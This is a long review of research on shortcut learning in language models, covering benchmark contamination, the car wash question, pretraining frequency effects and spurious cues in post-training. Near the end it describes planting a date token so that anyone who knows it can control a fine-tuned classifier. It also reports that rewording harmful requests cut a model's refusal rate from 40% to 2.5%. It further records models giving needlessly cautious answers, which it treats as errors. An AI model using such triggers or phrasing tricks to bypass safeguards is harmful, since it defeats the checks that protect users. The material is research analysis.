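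Smaller models almost always got the problem wrong, while the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were right much more often, usually by correct reasoning. The later version of the study, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026), reports that reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did clearly better, but their accuracy still varied widely between equivalent versions of the problem. The problem has been public since June 2024, so a newer model could answer it correctly from memory.

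### Contamination and fragile reasoning

A test is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data. The model can then match a question to a stored answer, a shortcut that works only for that exact test. More pretraining data may make this worse, since a larger sample of the web probably contains more copies of a popular test. Fragile reasoning is a different fault, in which a model works out an answer from the question but irrelevant details can lead it to a wrong one.

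Comparing a model's results on an original question and its variants tests for contamination, as long as the variants are equally hard. Comparing results across the variants tests for fragility, because the model is unlikely to have memorised any of them. The gap between GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic could therefore come from contamination, larger numbers or both, while GPT-4's uneven answers about Alice's family suggest fragility. GSM-NoOp mostly tests how models handle a misleading clause.

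Singh and colleagues found some direct signs that models had memorised answers. In a few faulty variants, the numbers had been changed by mistake, so the memorised answer was no longer right, but models still gave it. They also applied their method to three tests outside school mathematics. Models lost about 5% on part of BIG-Bench Hard, released in 2022, almost nothing on LogicBench, from 2024, and nothing on NLR-BIRD, from November 2025. Contamination would produce larger losses on older tests, as seen here, but the three tests also differ in subject and difficulty.

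Mathematical results from 2026 show that models do more than recite. In May, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...", an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November, as Sophie Huiberts described in "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!", OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns short paths along the edges of many-dimensional solids. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified it. Neither disproof existed before, so a model could not have memorised it. Both results also meet Mirzadeh and colleagues' definition of logical reasoning, since the goals were novel.

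These proofs do not rule out local shortcuts. A model that wrongly subtracts the small kiwis one time in ten could still find a new proof, because a mathematician or a checking program can reject any number of failed attempts until one is valid. On a word problem, a model usually gets one attempt, and nobody checks the steps.

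## Everyday questions with an unstated condition

The irrelevant clauses in GSM-NoOp mislead a model by adding a detail. A question can also mislead by leaving out a condition that any listener would fill in. In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that the aim was to wash the car, and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, lists the chatbots as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The company Opper AI then put the question to 53 models. According to Li and colleagues, 42 of them recommended walking on a single try, and only five answered correctly ten times out of ten.

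The question is no longer very useful as a test. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, says models have learned the answer because the example is all over Reddit. A newer model that answers "drive" may be repeating text from its training data.

### Varying the distance

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues measured how much the distance and the purpose of the trip each influence the answer. They gave seven open-weight models the car wash question and computed

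s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive),

where p(walk) and p(drive) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. The score is positive when the model favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the car has no part in the errand. A model that understood the condition would favour driving to the car wash by the same margin at every distance. Only its coffee shop score would fall as the distance grew.

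None of the seven models behaved like this. Their car wash scores fell with distance in nearly the same way as their coffee shop scores, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The purpose of the trip shifted the scores towards driving at every distance but did not remove the effect of distance.

| Model | Switches to driving for coffee at | Switches to driving to the car wash at | Average shift in s |
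|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 km | 1 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 km | 200 m | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 km | 500 m | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 km | 2 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 km | 1 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | never | 3 km | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 m | 10 m | −2.5 |

GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving in all six wordings of the original question, while the other six models favoured walking in all six. It got the question right mainly because it had little preference for walking even without the condition. For a coffee shop 10 metres away its score was 0.9, compared with 4.6 for GPT-OSS-20B and 26.7 for Qwen3-4B. The condition did not affect it much more than it affected GPT-OSS-20B. The larger model's score shifted by −2.5, which divides the odds of walking by about 12, and the smaller model's shifted by −2.0, which divides them by about 7. Among the four Qwen3 models, size made no consistent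 difference.

These scores come from the probabilities of a one-word answer, given before the model has written anything else. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking even when the question described a coffee shop as "only" 100 kilometres away. It would be unlikely to recommend this in an ordinary conversation, so the experiment is better evidence of what influences a model's immediate answer than of the advice a user would get.

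### Other hidden conditions

Li and colleagues wrote a broader test of 500 prompts, of which 142 were basic questions with a hidden condition that makes the tempting answer wrong. The condition might be that an object has to be present, as at the car wash, that a person can't carry a sofa on foot, that a car has a flat tyre, that a petrol station doesn't mend tyres, or that a shop has already closed. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and another language model graded the answers.

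The models averaged 84.2% accuracy on the 142 questions, ranging from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. They were least accurate, at 61.5%, on the car wash type, where an object has to be present. Average accuracy on the other four types was between 81.7% and 93.3%. On 19 scenarios that the researchers wrote in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% when the cue was strong ("literally 50 meters from my front door") to 84.3% when it was weak ("about 2 miles away").

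Another 141 prompts removed the condition, so that the tempting answer became the right one. In one, the user is going to the car wash to pick up a gift card for a friend, so they should walk. The models did worse on these prompts, averaging 73.9%. But the rewritten prompts differed from the originals by an average of ten words in length, and often in other major ways, so it was hard to tell what caused the errors.

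### Selectivity

The researchers therefore built a stricter test of 100 question pairs. The two versions of a question differ by a single fact and by no more than two words in length. A pair qualified only if human raters preferred one action when the condition holds and the other when it does not, and two auditors checked that nothing else had changed. Ten models chose between the two actions seven times for each version.

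Call the action that respects the condition the cautious one, such as driving to the car wash. Selectivity is

S = p(cautious action when the condition holds) − p(cautious action when it does not).

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action every time the condition held and 18% of the time when it did not, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. A model that always chose the cautious action when the condition held, and never when it did not, would score 1. The table shows five of the ten models, the human raters and a hypothetical model that always picks the cautious action.

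| | Cautious when the condition holds | Cautious when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 |
| Always cautious | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A model that always chose the cautious answer would get every trick question right without reading it, so a general preference for caution is itself a shortcut on a test made up only of such questions. Paired scoring detects this preference by also asking each question with the condition removed, and it changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first among the ten models when the condition held but fourth on selectivity, while DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second.

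The models' selectivity ranged from 0.41 to 0.88, and the best model was level with the raters' 0.87. That comparison slightly favours the raters, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. The best models' remaining errors were nearly all from too much caution. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually gave the cautious answer to both versions in 12 of the 100 pairs, and there was no pair in which it usually missed a condition that held. GPT-5.4 was too cautious in 29 pairs and missed the condition in eight.

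Most of the missed conditions were still in questions of the car wash type. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action in only 47% of its answers to these questions, but in all of its answers to the other four types. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models said to drive 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question of the car wash type correctly, so not all large models have this weakness.

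Stating the condition helped the models that tended to miss it. It raised Llama 4 Scout's rate of cautious answers by 16 points more than adding an equally long clause without the condition. That clause made almost no difference, so the gain came from the condition and not the added length. This agrees with the claim in *BrainBench* that models know the relevant facts but fail to use them. The same fix doesn't apply to the other error, applying a condition that is absent, because there is no condition to state.

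### Requests that cannot work

Some requests ask for help with a plan that cannot work. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 of these in a benchmark called SaliTrap. The user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, refuel an electric car at a petrol station, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes prices, distances or schedules that could prompt a model to calculate. A model passes if it points out the problem and does not supply a plan.

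Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 12 models, at 54.8%, and eight scored below 30%. Models did worse on requests with more numbers. Some answers identified the problem but went ahead with the task anyway, including 44.0% of GLM-5.1's. The models could usually explain the impossibility when asked about it directly, without the surrounding task.

These scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers tested candidate questions on a strong model, kept the ones it failed, and rewrote the others to hide the problem better. The benchmark also consists entirely of impossible requests, so a model could improve its score by objecting more readily to everything.

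The results also differ sharply from those on the 100 pairs. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on those pairs, passed only 14.4% of the SaliTrap requests, the third-lowest score. A likely reason is that the pairs only require the model to choose between two stated actions, while SaliTrap requires it to question a plan that the user has presented as settled.

### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

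Jo tested whether instructions could correct the car wash answer, running each prompt 20 times on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. With no instructions, the model never answered "drive." When told about the user's car and that it was parked in the driveway, it answered correctly six times. When told to write out the situation, task, action and result, with no added facts, it answered correctly 17 times. In all 17, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures as getting the person there.

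With 20 tries, 17 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 62% to 97%. The gain also depended on the surrounding prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the same instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right 100 times out of 100. Inside a working product's prompt of more than 60 lines, the instructions produced no right answers in 20 tries with one user profile and six with another. That prompt also told the model to lead with specifics, which seems to have made it commit to an answer before it reasoned. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car had to be there. Models are generally sensitive to a prompt's layout and wording, so it is not surprising that a fix found in one prompt fails in another.

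Neither study asked about a trip on which walking was right, so an instruction that made the model always recommend driving would have looked like a complete success. Li and colleagues checked for this on the 100 pairs by giving four models each of three instructions: to think step by step, to list what must be true for the goal to succeed, and to break the goal into steps. After correction for the number of tests, one of the 12 combinations showed a statistically significant improvement in selectivity, a gain of 0.04 when DeepSeek R1 was told to break the goal into steps. Six of the 12 estimated effects were negative.

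A fourth instruction asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 remained as accurate as before when the condition held, but it chose the cautious action far more often when the condition was absent, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A test containing only questions where the condition held would not have shown this decline.

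On the earlier 500 prompts, asking Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions raised its overall score from 51.2% to 57.8%, counting a prompt only if all ten answers were right. But the gain came from the prompts without a hidden condition, and its score on those with one fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds. The two tests differ in their wording, answer format and scoring, so it is unclear why their results for GPT-5.4 differ. Wu and colleagues also report that a short instruction removes much of the failure on SaliTrap, but all of SaliTrap's requests are traps, so the instruction also needs to be tested on requests that are not.

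Paired questions can also mislead an automatic grader. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade both versions of each question with the same guide, which described the hidden condition. On the versions where the condition was absent, the model marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When the guide left out the description, the model agreed with the answer key every time.

### Getting easy questions right every time

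Li and colleagues collected the answers on the 100 pairs in July 2026. The strongest models now are newer, and they do well on at least one set of everyday trick questions. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, some of them deliberately misleading. Nine people averaged 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The benchmark's website has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model tested.

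*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests how consistently models answer easy questions. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of a starting question and three close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the test is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be.

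The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter measure, a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers all four correctly on each of four tries. By that measure the five averaged 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The weakest models passed fewer than one family in five.

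A model that answered every question correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families, and they are dependable on the rest.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, although only 316 of the 544 questions came with a picture. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the two most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text questions.

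A miscount is weak evidence of a shortcut unless the wrong number is the one general knowledge would predict, as it usually was for the altered pictures in CounterCount. Current models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people answer reliably and that a model can't answer from the text or from general knowledge. Some of the remaining errors on pictures are therefore probably failures to see what is there, which removing shortcuts would not correct.

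## How the pretraining text shapes the remaining shortcuts

Many of the errors described so far would be right answers in the usual case, since people usually walk short distances and rabbits usually have two ears. This suggests that the errors depend on what is common in the pretraining text. Some developers publish that text along with the model, so researchers can count how often a word, a number or a kind of sentence occurs in it. Most such studies correlate these counts with a model's errors. A few change the text and retrain the model, which is the only direct test of whether the text causes the errors.

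### Common numbers and likely sentences

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), an early study of this kind, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested arithmetic in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with a public pretraining corpus called the Pile. They ranked the first number in each question by how often it occurs in the Pile. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model got 35.9% of multiplication questions right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. On addition questions, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points.

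Two smaller models from the same developer were less accurate than GPT-J, and their successes were mostly on frequent numbers. Their gaps were smaller, but a model that gets almost everything wrong or almost everything right cannot have a large gap. When GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, it reached 100% with 16 examples and the gap disappeared. A frequency gap may therefore widen and then close as models improve at a task.

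Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim. Frequent numbers are often round, and 20 × 18 is easier than 23 × 18 for anyone.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by using tasks in which the content should make no difference. One was decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so the solver moves every letter back 13 places whatever the message. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the messages that were ordinary sentences from a news site and 13% of those that were unlikely strings of words. When asked to count 29 letters, it answered 30, a number much more common in text.

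Task frequency also mattered. Rot-13 is about 60 times as common in web text as rot-2, which moves each letter two places and is no harder, but GPT-4 did much better on rot-13. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when the researchers changed the numbers to 7/5 and 31, it gave 457.6 instead of the correct 490.2. OpenAI had not released GPT-4's training text, so McCoy and colleagues could vary the questions but not the text. Their results are good evidence that GPT-4 favoured likely answers and familiar tasks, but weaker evidence about which training texts caused this.

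### Why a stronger model still shows the effect

McCoy and colleagues explain the preference for likely answers with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right is how well the input fits a possible answer. The second, the prior, is how likely the answer is as text, before considering the input. With a cipher, only one message fits the input, so the prior should not matter. But a model that decodes imperfectly leaves some probability on other messages, so the prior influences its choice. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's answers should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it does.

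Suppose a coded message decodes to "They are building a jungle", and the model is choosing between "jungle" and "bridge" for the last word. In ordinary text, "bridge" is 20 times as likely to end that sentence, so the prior odds of "jungle" are 1 to 20. If the model reads the coded letters poorly, they might favour "jungle" by only 4 to 1. The combined odds are then 4 to 20, or 1 to 5, and the model answers "bridge". If it reads them well enough to favour "jungle" by 100 to 1, the combined odds are 5 to 1 and it answers "jungle".

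| Prior odds of the right answer | Odds after evidence of 4 to 1 | Odds after evidence of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 (right) | 100 to 1 (right) |
| 1 to 20 | 1 to 5 (wrong) | 5 to 1 (right) |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 250 (wrong) | 1 to 10 (wrong) |

A stronger model can overcome the prior in most cases but still give the usual answer when the right one is very rare. The prior helps when the input is incomplete. If some of the letters were missing, "bridge" would be the best guess. The prior produces a shortcut only when the input determines the answer and the model follows the prior anyway.

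*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports roughly this pattern in o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model did much better than earlier ones, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It was about as good at rare tasks as at common ones, except when the tasks were made harder. For example, it was about equally good at sorting words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but substantially worse at reverse order when all the words began with "i". It also wrote many more tokens of reasoning to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first, a difference that accuracy alone would not show because it got almost all of both right.

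The odds of the right answer may also predict which abilities a model loses when a developer compresses it to reduce running costs. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order* (2026) reports experiments that damaged or compressed language models and tracked which answers failed first. Within a task, facts with rare answers failed first. Across tasks, the best predictor of the order of failure was the average gap in log-probability between the right answer and the strongest wrong one, which is the logarithm of the odds in the example above. In six of seven models, this gap predicted the order better than the undamaged model's accuracy did. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how close they are to falling back on the usual answer.

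### Looking up a model's errors in its corpus

In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a model's token predictions with its pretraining text. They used OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, because they could search that text. For a wrong token in the model's reasoning, they ranked the model's 20 most probable tokens at that point by probability and by how often each follows the preceding words in the corpus, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed. In one case, the model miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5 times". The agreement was 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the number may have come from common phrasing and not from the list.

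Li and colleagues made the same comparison with words in the question and with earlier parts of the answer. The immediately preceding words had the highest score for up to 67% of the wrong tokens. This is weak evidence of a shortcut. Language models learn to predict the next token, so the rankings should often agree when the answer is right too, and the researchers found that they often did. They also report that accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82.0% to 25.6% when they put the problems into rarer forms, but these included longer numbers and base 2, which are harder as well as rarer.

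Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) better distinguished shortcuts from ignorance in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*. They asked ten models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, questions such as which of two rivers was longer, and separately asked for each river's length. Ranking the rivers by a model's own figures gave more accurate answers than asking the model to compare them directly. The models often did not use knowledge they had, as reported in *BrainBench* for everyday questions.

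The researchers then selected pairs so that each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. The order of the two names had the largest effect. Fame had a smaller effect, with models of every size about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger thing was also the better known. The 32-billion-parameter models relied more on their own figures when those figures were accurate, but the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B knew the figures better than some much larger models but did worse at the comparisons, so the larger models' advantage here was in using what they knew.

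### Changing the text and training again

The studies so far don't show whether frequent mentions cause a preference for famous names, because famous countries and rivers differ from obscure ones in many other ways. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tested this by training models from scratch on different texts. One of their questions was which of two countries has the larger area. France occurs 211.5 million times in the OLMo 2 pretraining text and Brazil 67.3 million, though Brazil has about 15 times the area. But across all countries, larger ones tend to occur more often (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so the number of mentions is a spurious feature that usually gives the right answer.

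The models had 163 million parameters, too few to learn the task from ordinary text, so the researchers mixed in sentences that state the correct comparison. At each stage of training, they checked what best predicted the model's choices: how often it had seen each country, which country came first in the question, or the true areas.

| Share of comparison sentences in the text | Follows frequency | Follows position | Follows area |
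|---|---|---|---|
| None | Early | To the end | Never |
| 0.01% | Early | To the end | Never |
| 0.1% | Early | For a while | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Early | Never | Within the first 1,000 steps |

With too few comparison sentences, the models stopped favouring the more frequent country but started favouring whichever country appeared in a particular position in the question.

Chan and colleagues then selected texts in which every country occurred about equally often. The early preference for frequent countries became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when the added sentences were balanced too. In the models trained on unbalanced text, the preference shrank but never went away completely. The models trained on balanced text also learned earlier to compare areas. This is causal evidence, since only the text differed between runs. As the researchers acknowledge, though, the selection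 may have changed more than the counts, because dropping articles about American politics and adding ones about Madagascar also changes the subject matter.

The evidence for larger models is only observational. It comes from applying the same analysis to saved versions of the OLMo 2 models, which had trained on ordinary text. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters kept choosing by position and never learned to compare areas. The 13-billion model learned to do so after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. The earliest saved version of the 32-billion model favored the more frequent name on 15 of 18 kinds of question. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller of two things, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so partial knowledge alone does not explain the pattern.

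The 163-million-parameter model learned from text with 0.1% comparison sentences what a 7-billion-parameter model did not learn from ordinary text. The small model had an advantage because the added sentences used the same wording and countries as the test, so it could have memorised some of the answers. Still, the result suggests that the amount of relevant text can matter more than the number of parameters.

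### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

A corpus can also link the form of a sentence to a topic. If most questions of the form "Where is Paris located?" are about geography, a model may take that form as a sign that the answer is a country. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* describes a model that answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech as the real question.

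To test the idea, the researchers built 21,606 training examples from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own neutrally worded sentence pattern, such as one thing having "a fundamental association with" another. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on these examples, then tested the same facts in their usual pattern and in the pattern of another subject. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned versions.

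| Model | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% |

The drop did not vary consistently with model size. Within the usual pattern, the models also scored at least 90% when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, so the words that changed the meaning had almost no effect on the answers. Larger models did better on a paraphrase as long as the subject stayed the same, scoring 53%, 75% and 84% from smallest to largest.

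This experiment provides causal evidence about fine-tuning, not pretraining. The neutral wording also makes the drop hard to interpret. A sentence saying that Paris is associated with something does not specify whether the answer should be a country or a continent. The pattern was the main sign of which one the training data required, so a model that used it was relying on the information available, much like the models that sorted sentences by the word "the" in Warstadt and colleagues' ambiguous tasks.

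For released models, the researchers needed a different method. They took tasks from FlanV2, the instruction collection mentioned earlier, and tried each example with many phrasings. If a model answered correctly with a phrasing, they counted that phrasing as belonging to the example's subject, and otherwise as foreign to it. They then replaced some words with synonyms and tested again. On judging the sentiment of posts, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with phrasings that belonged to the subject and 48% with foreign ones, while GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%.

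Much of this gap probably comes from the method itself. A model that fails with one phrasing will often fail with a near copy, whether the cause is the phrasing's link to a subject or just its awkwardness. Llama-4-Maverick's scores on a second task, natural language inference, hardly differed between the two groups.

Surrounding 1,000 harmful requests with wording typical of unrelated tasks also changed how often the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B refused them, from 40% to as little as 2.5% or as much as 78.5%. The model seems to have learned when to refuse partly from how requests are phrased. The paper recommends varying the sentence patterns within each subject, which should weaken such links, but it did not test this.

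### Why larger models learn rarer things

Frequency and size seem to be able to substitute for each other to some extent. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain why. Their theory concerns a simple network that learns several tasks at once and has room for only N features. Each feature has a utility

u = π × λ,

where π is the share of the training data that comes from the feature's task and λ is how much the feature contributes to that task. The best the network can do is keep the N features with the highest utility.

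For example, suppose 95% of the data come from a common task and 5% from a rare one, and in each task the features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The common task's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, so it ranks fifth, and a network with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task however long it trains. A developer can change this by making room for a fifth feature or by raising the rare task's share of the data to 15%, which moves its best feature up to third place.

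The network also has to retain what it learns about a rare task from one example to the next. While it still makes errors on the common tasks, each training step on them changes the network a lot and overwrites what it learned from the last rare example. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop. A larger network learns the common tasks almost completely, so these changes become small and it retains what it learned from the rare example until the next one.

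One experiment withheld a rare task for part of training and then supplied all the missed examples at once. This kept the total number of examples the same, to separate the effect of forgetting from that of having too few examples. Longer gaps made every network worse at the rare task, but the decline was far larger in narrow networks.

They then pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they had inserted two invented tasks. One task was to compare two arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch, the group of texts used in one training step, to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they also correctly answered pairs that were not in the training data, so they had learned the rule. Changes caused by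 the ordinary text often interfered with the parts of the 20-million-parameter model that handled the task, but there was almost no such interference in the 1-billion-parameter model.

This is the strongest evidence in this area that model size itself matters, because the researchers varied parameter count and task frequency separately and trained a new model each time. It covers only two artificial tasks and models far smaller than those in commercial use.

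Counterexamples to a shortcut are also rare, and on this account a larger model should retain more of what it learns from each one. That fits Bandel and colleagues' finding that larger models predicted improbable sentences better before any fine-tuning. But Huang and colleagues' invented tasks had no common rule that gave wrong answers, whereas the right answer to a question about driving to a car wash 50 metres away conflicts with a great deal of text about walking short distances. Chan and colleagues' experiments are closer to the car wash question, since a model can rely on how often a country is named instead of on its area. The models needed enough comparison sentences to learn the right rule, and those trained on unbalanced text still did better when the right answer was the more frequent name.

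The theory also implies that scaling up will not remove every shortcut. A larger network keeps less useful features, but exceptions in web text vary so widely in rarity that some will always fall below the cut-off. When a developer can identify an exception, adding examples of it may be more efficient than adding parameters, as Huang and colleagues suggest. Their experiments with gaps between examples imply that a small model should learn more from those examples if they are spread through the training text than if they are presented together.

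## What post-training and longer reasoning remove or add

Post-training has up to three stages, and each brings new training data that can contain new spurious features or counterexamples to old ones. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers. Preference training uses judgments of answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one, while Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only answers labelled good or bad. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes out reasoning steps and is rewarded when the final answer is right.

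### Spurious examples in post-training data

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers built nine training sets and planted a pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. Some patterns created feature ambiguity, where good answers contained something unnecessary, such as a date, that bad answers lacked. Others created distributional narrowness, where good answers came from a small range, such as the numbers 1 to 5.

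The table gives accuracy on ordinary test questions, averaged over the three model sizes. The first figure in each cell is for 10% planted examples and the second is for 90%.

| Task and pattern in the good answers | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: contain certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: are between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
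| Document questions: contain certain words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Document questions: contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Document questions: come from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Document questions: are always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

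On two other instruction tasks, most models scored zero or close to it.

DPO and KTO did better on mathematics, and supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the document questions. But these differences were already present with 10% planted examples, so they probably reflect how well each method taught the task. The change in accuracy from 10% to 90% planted examples is better evidence about shortcuts. For planted words and dates, that change was less than 3 points under every method. These cues appear in the answer, so a model can add a needless date and still be right, and accuracy doesn't measure how often it does this. The "no answer" pattern lowered accuracy far more, especially after supervised fine-tuning.

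DPO was the most stable method, but its training was also gentler than supervised fine-tuning, with one pass through the data instead of three and about a seventh of the learning rate. The DPO models may simply have kept more of what they already knew. Larger size did not consistently help. With 90% "no answer" examples, the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller ones after supervised fine-tuning (7.0%) but better after KTO (31.2%).

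### Cheap fine-tuning and planted tokens

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each layer. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Brown University, tested how easily a model learns a planted cue through LoRA. It extends *LoRA Users Beware* (Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues, 2025).

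One experiment added a single date to the training texts of only one class, so the training data contained no counterexamples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model assigned 14,003 of 25,000 test texts to class 0. When the date had marked class 0 in training and then appeared in every test text, the model assigned 24,686 of them to class 0. When it had marked class 1, the model assigned 24,488 to class 1, so anyone who knew about the date could have used it to control the classifier.

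The effect of rank depended on how much text the experimenter planted. Mateos Salles measured reliance as accuracy on texts with the planted cue minus accuracy on clean texts. With one planted token in half of a class's film reviews, the gap widened as the rank rose. When the planted tokens amounted to 10% of each affected review's length, the gap for a 22-million-parameter model shrank from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64. A possible reason is that detecting a date takes only one direction while judging a review takes several, so a very low-rank correction can capture little besides the date. Even with a single token, the gap did not always widen with rank. In a 335-million-parameter model, it grew for country names but shrank slightly for dates, so choosing a particular rank is not a dependable defence.

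Training for 30,000 steps instead of 500 reduced the rank-1 gap from 20.1 to 5.3 points. With heavily marked reviews, the gap was below 1 point in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but 12.3 points in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The small gaps are hard to interpret because a classifier that is right on 95% of clean reviews can gain at most 5 points from the cue, however heavily it relies on that cue. Attempts to clean the data by paraphrasing the texts with language models or correcting their grammar with software left enough of the planted tokens to control later predictions.

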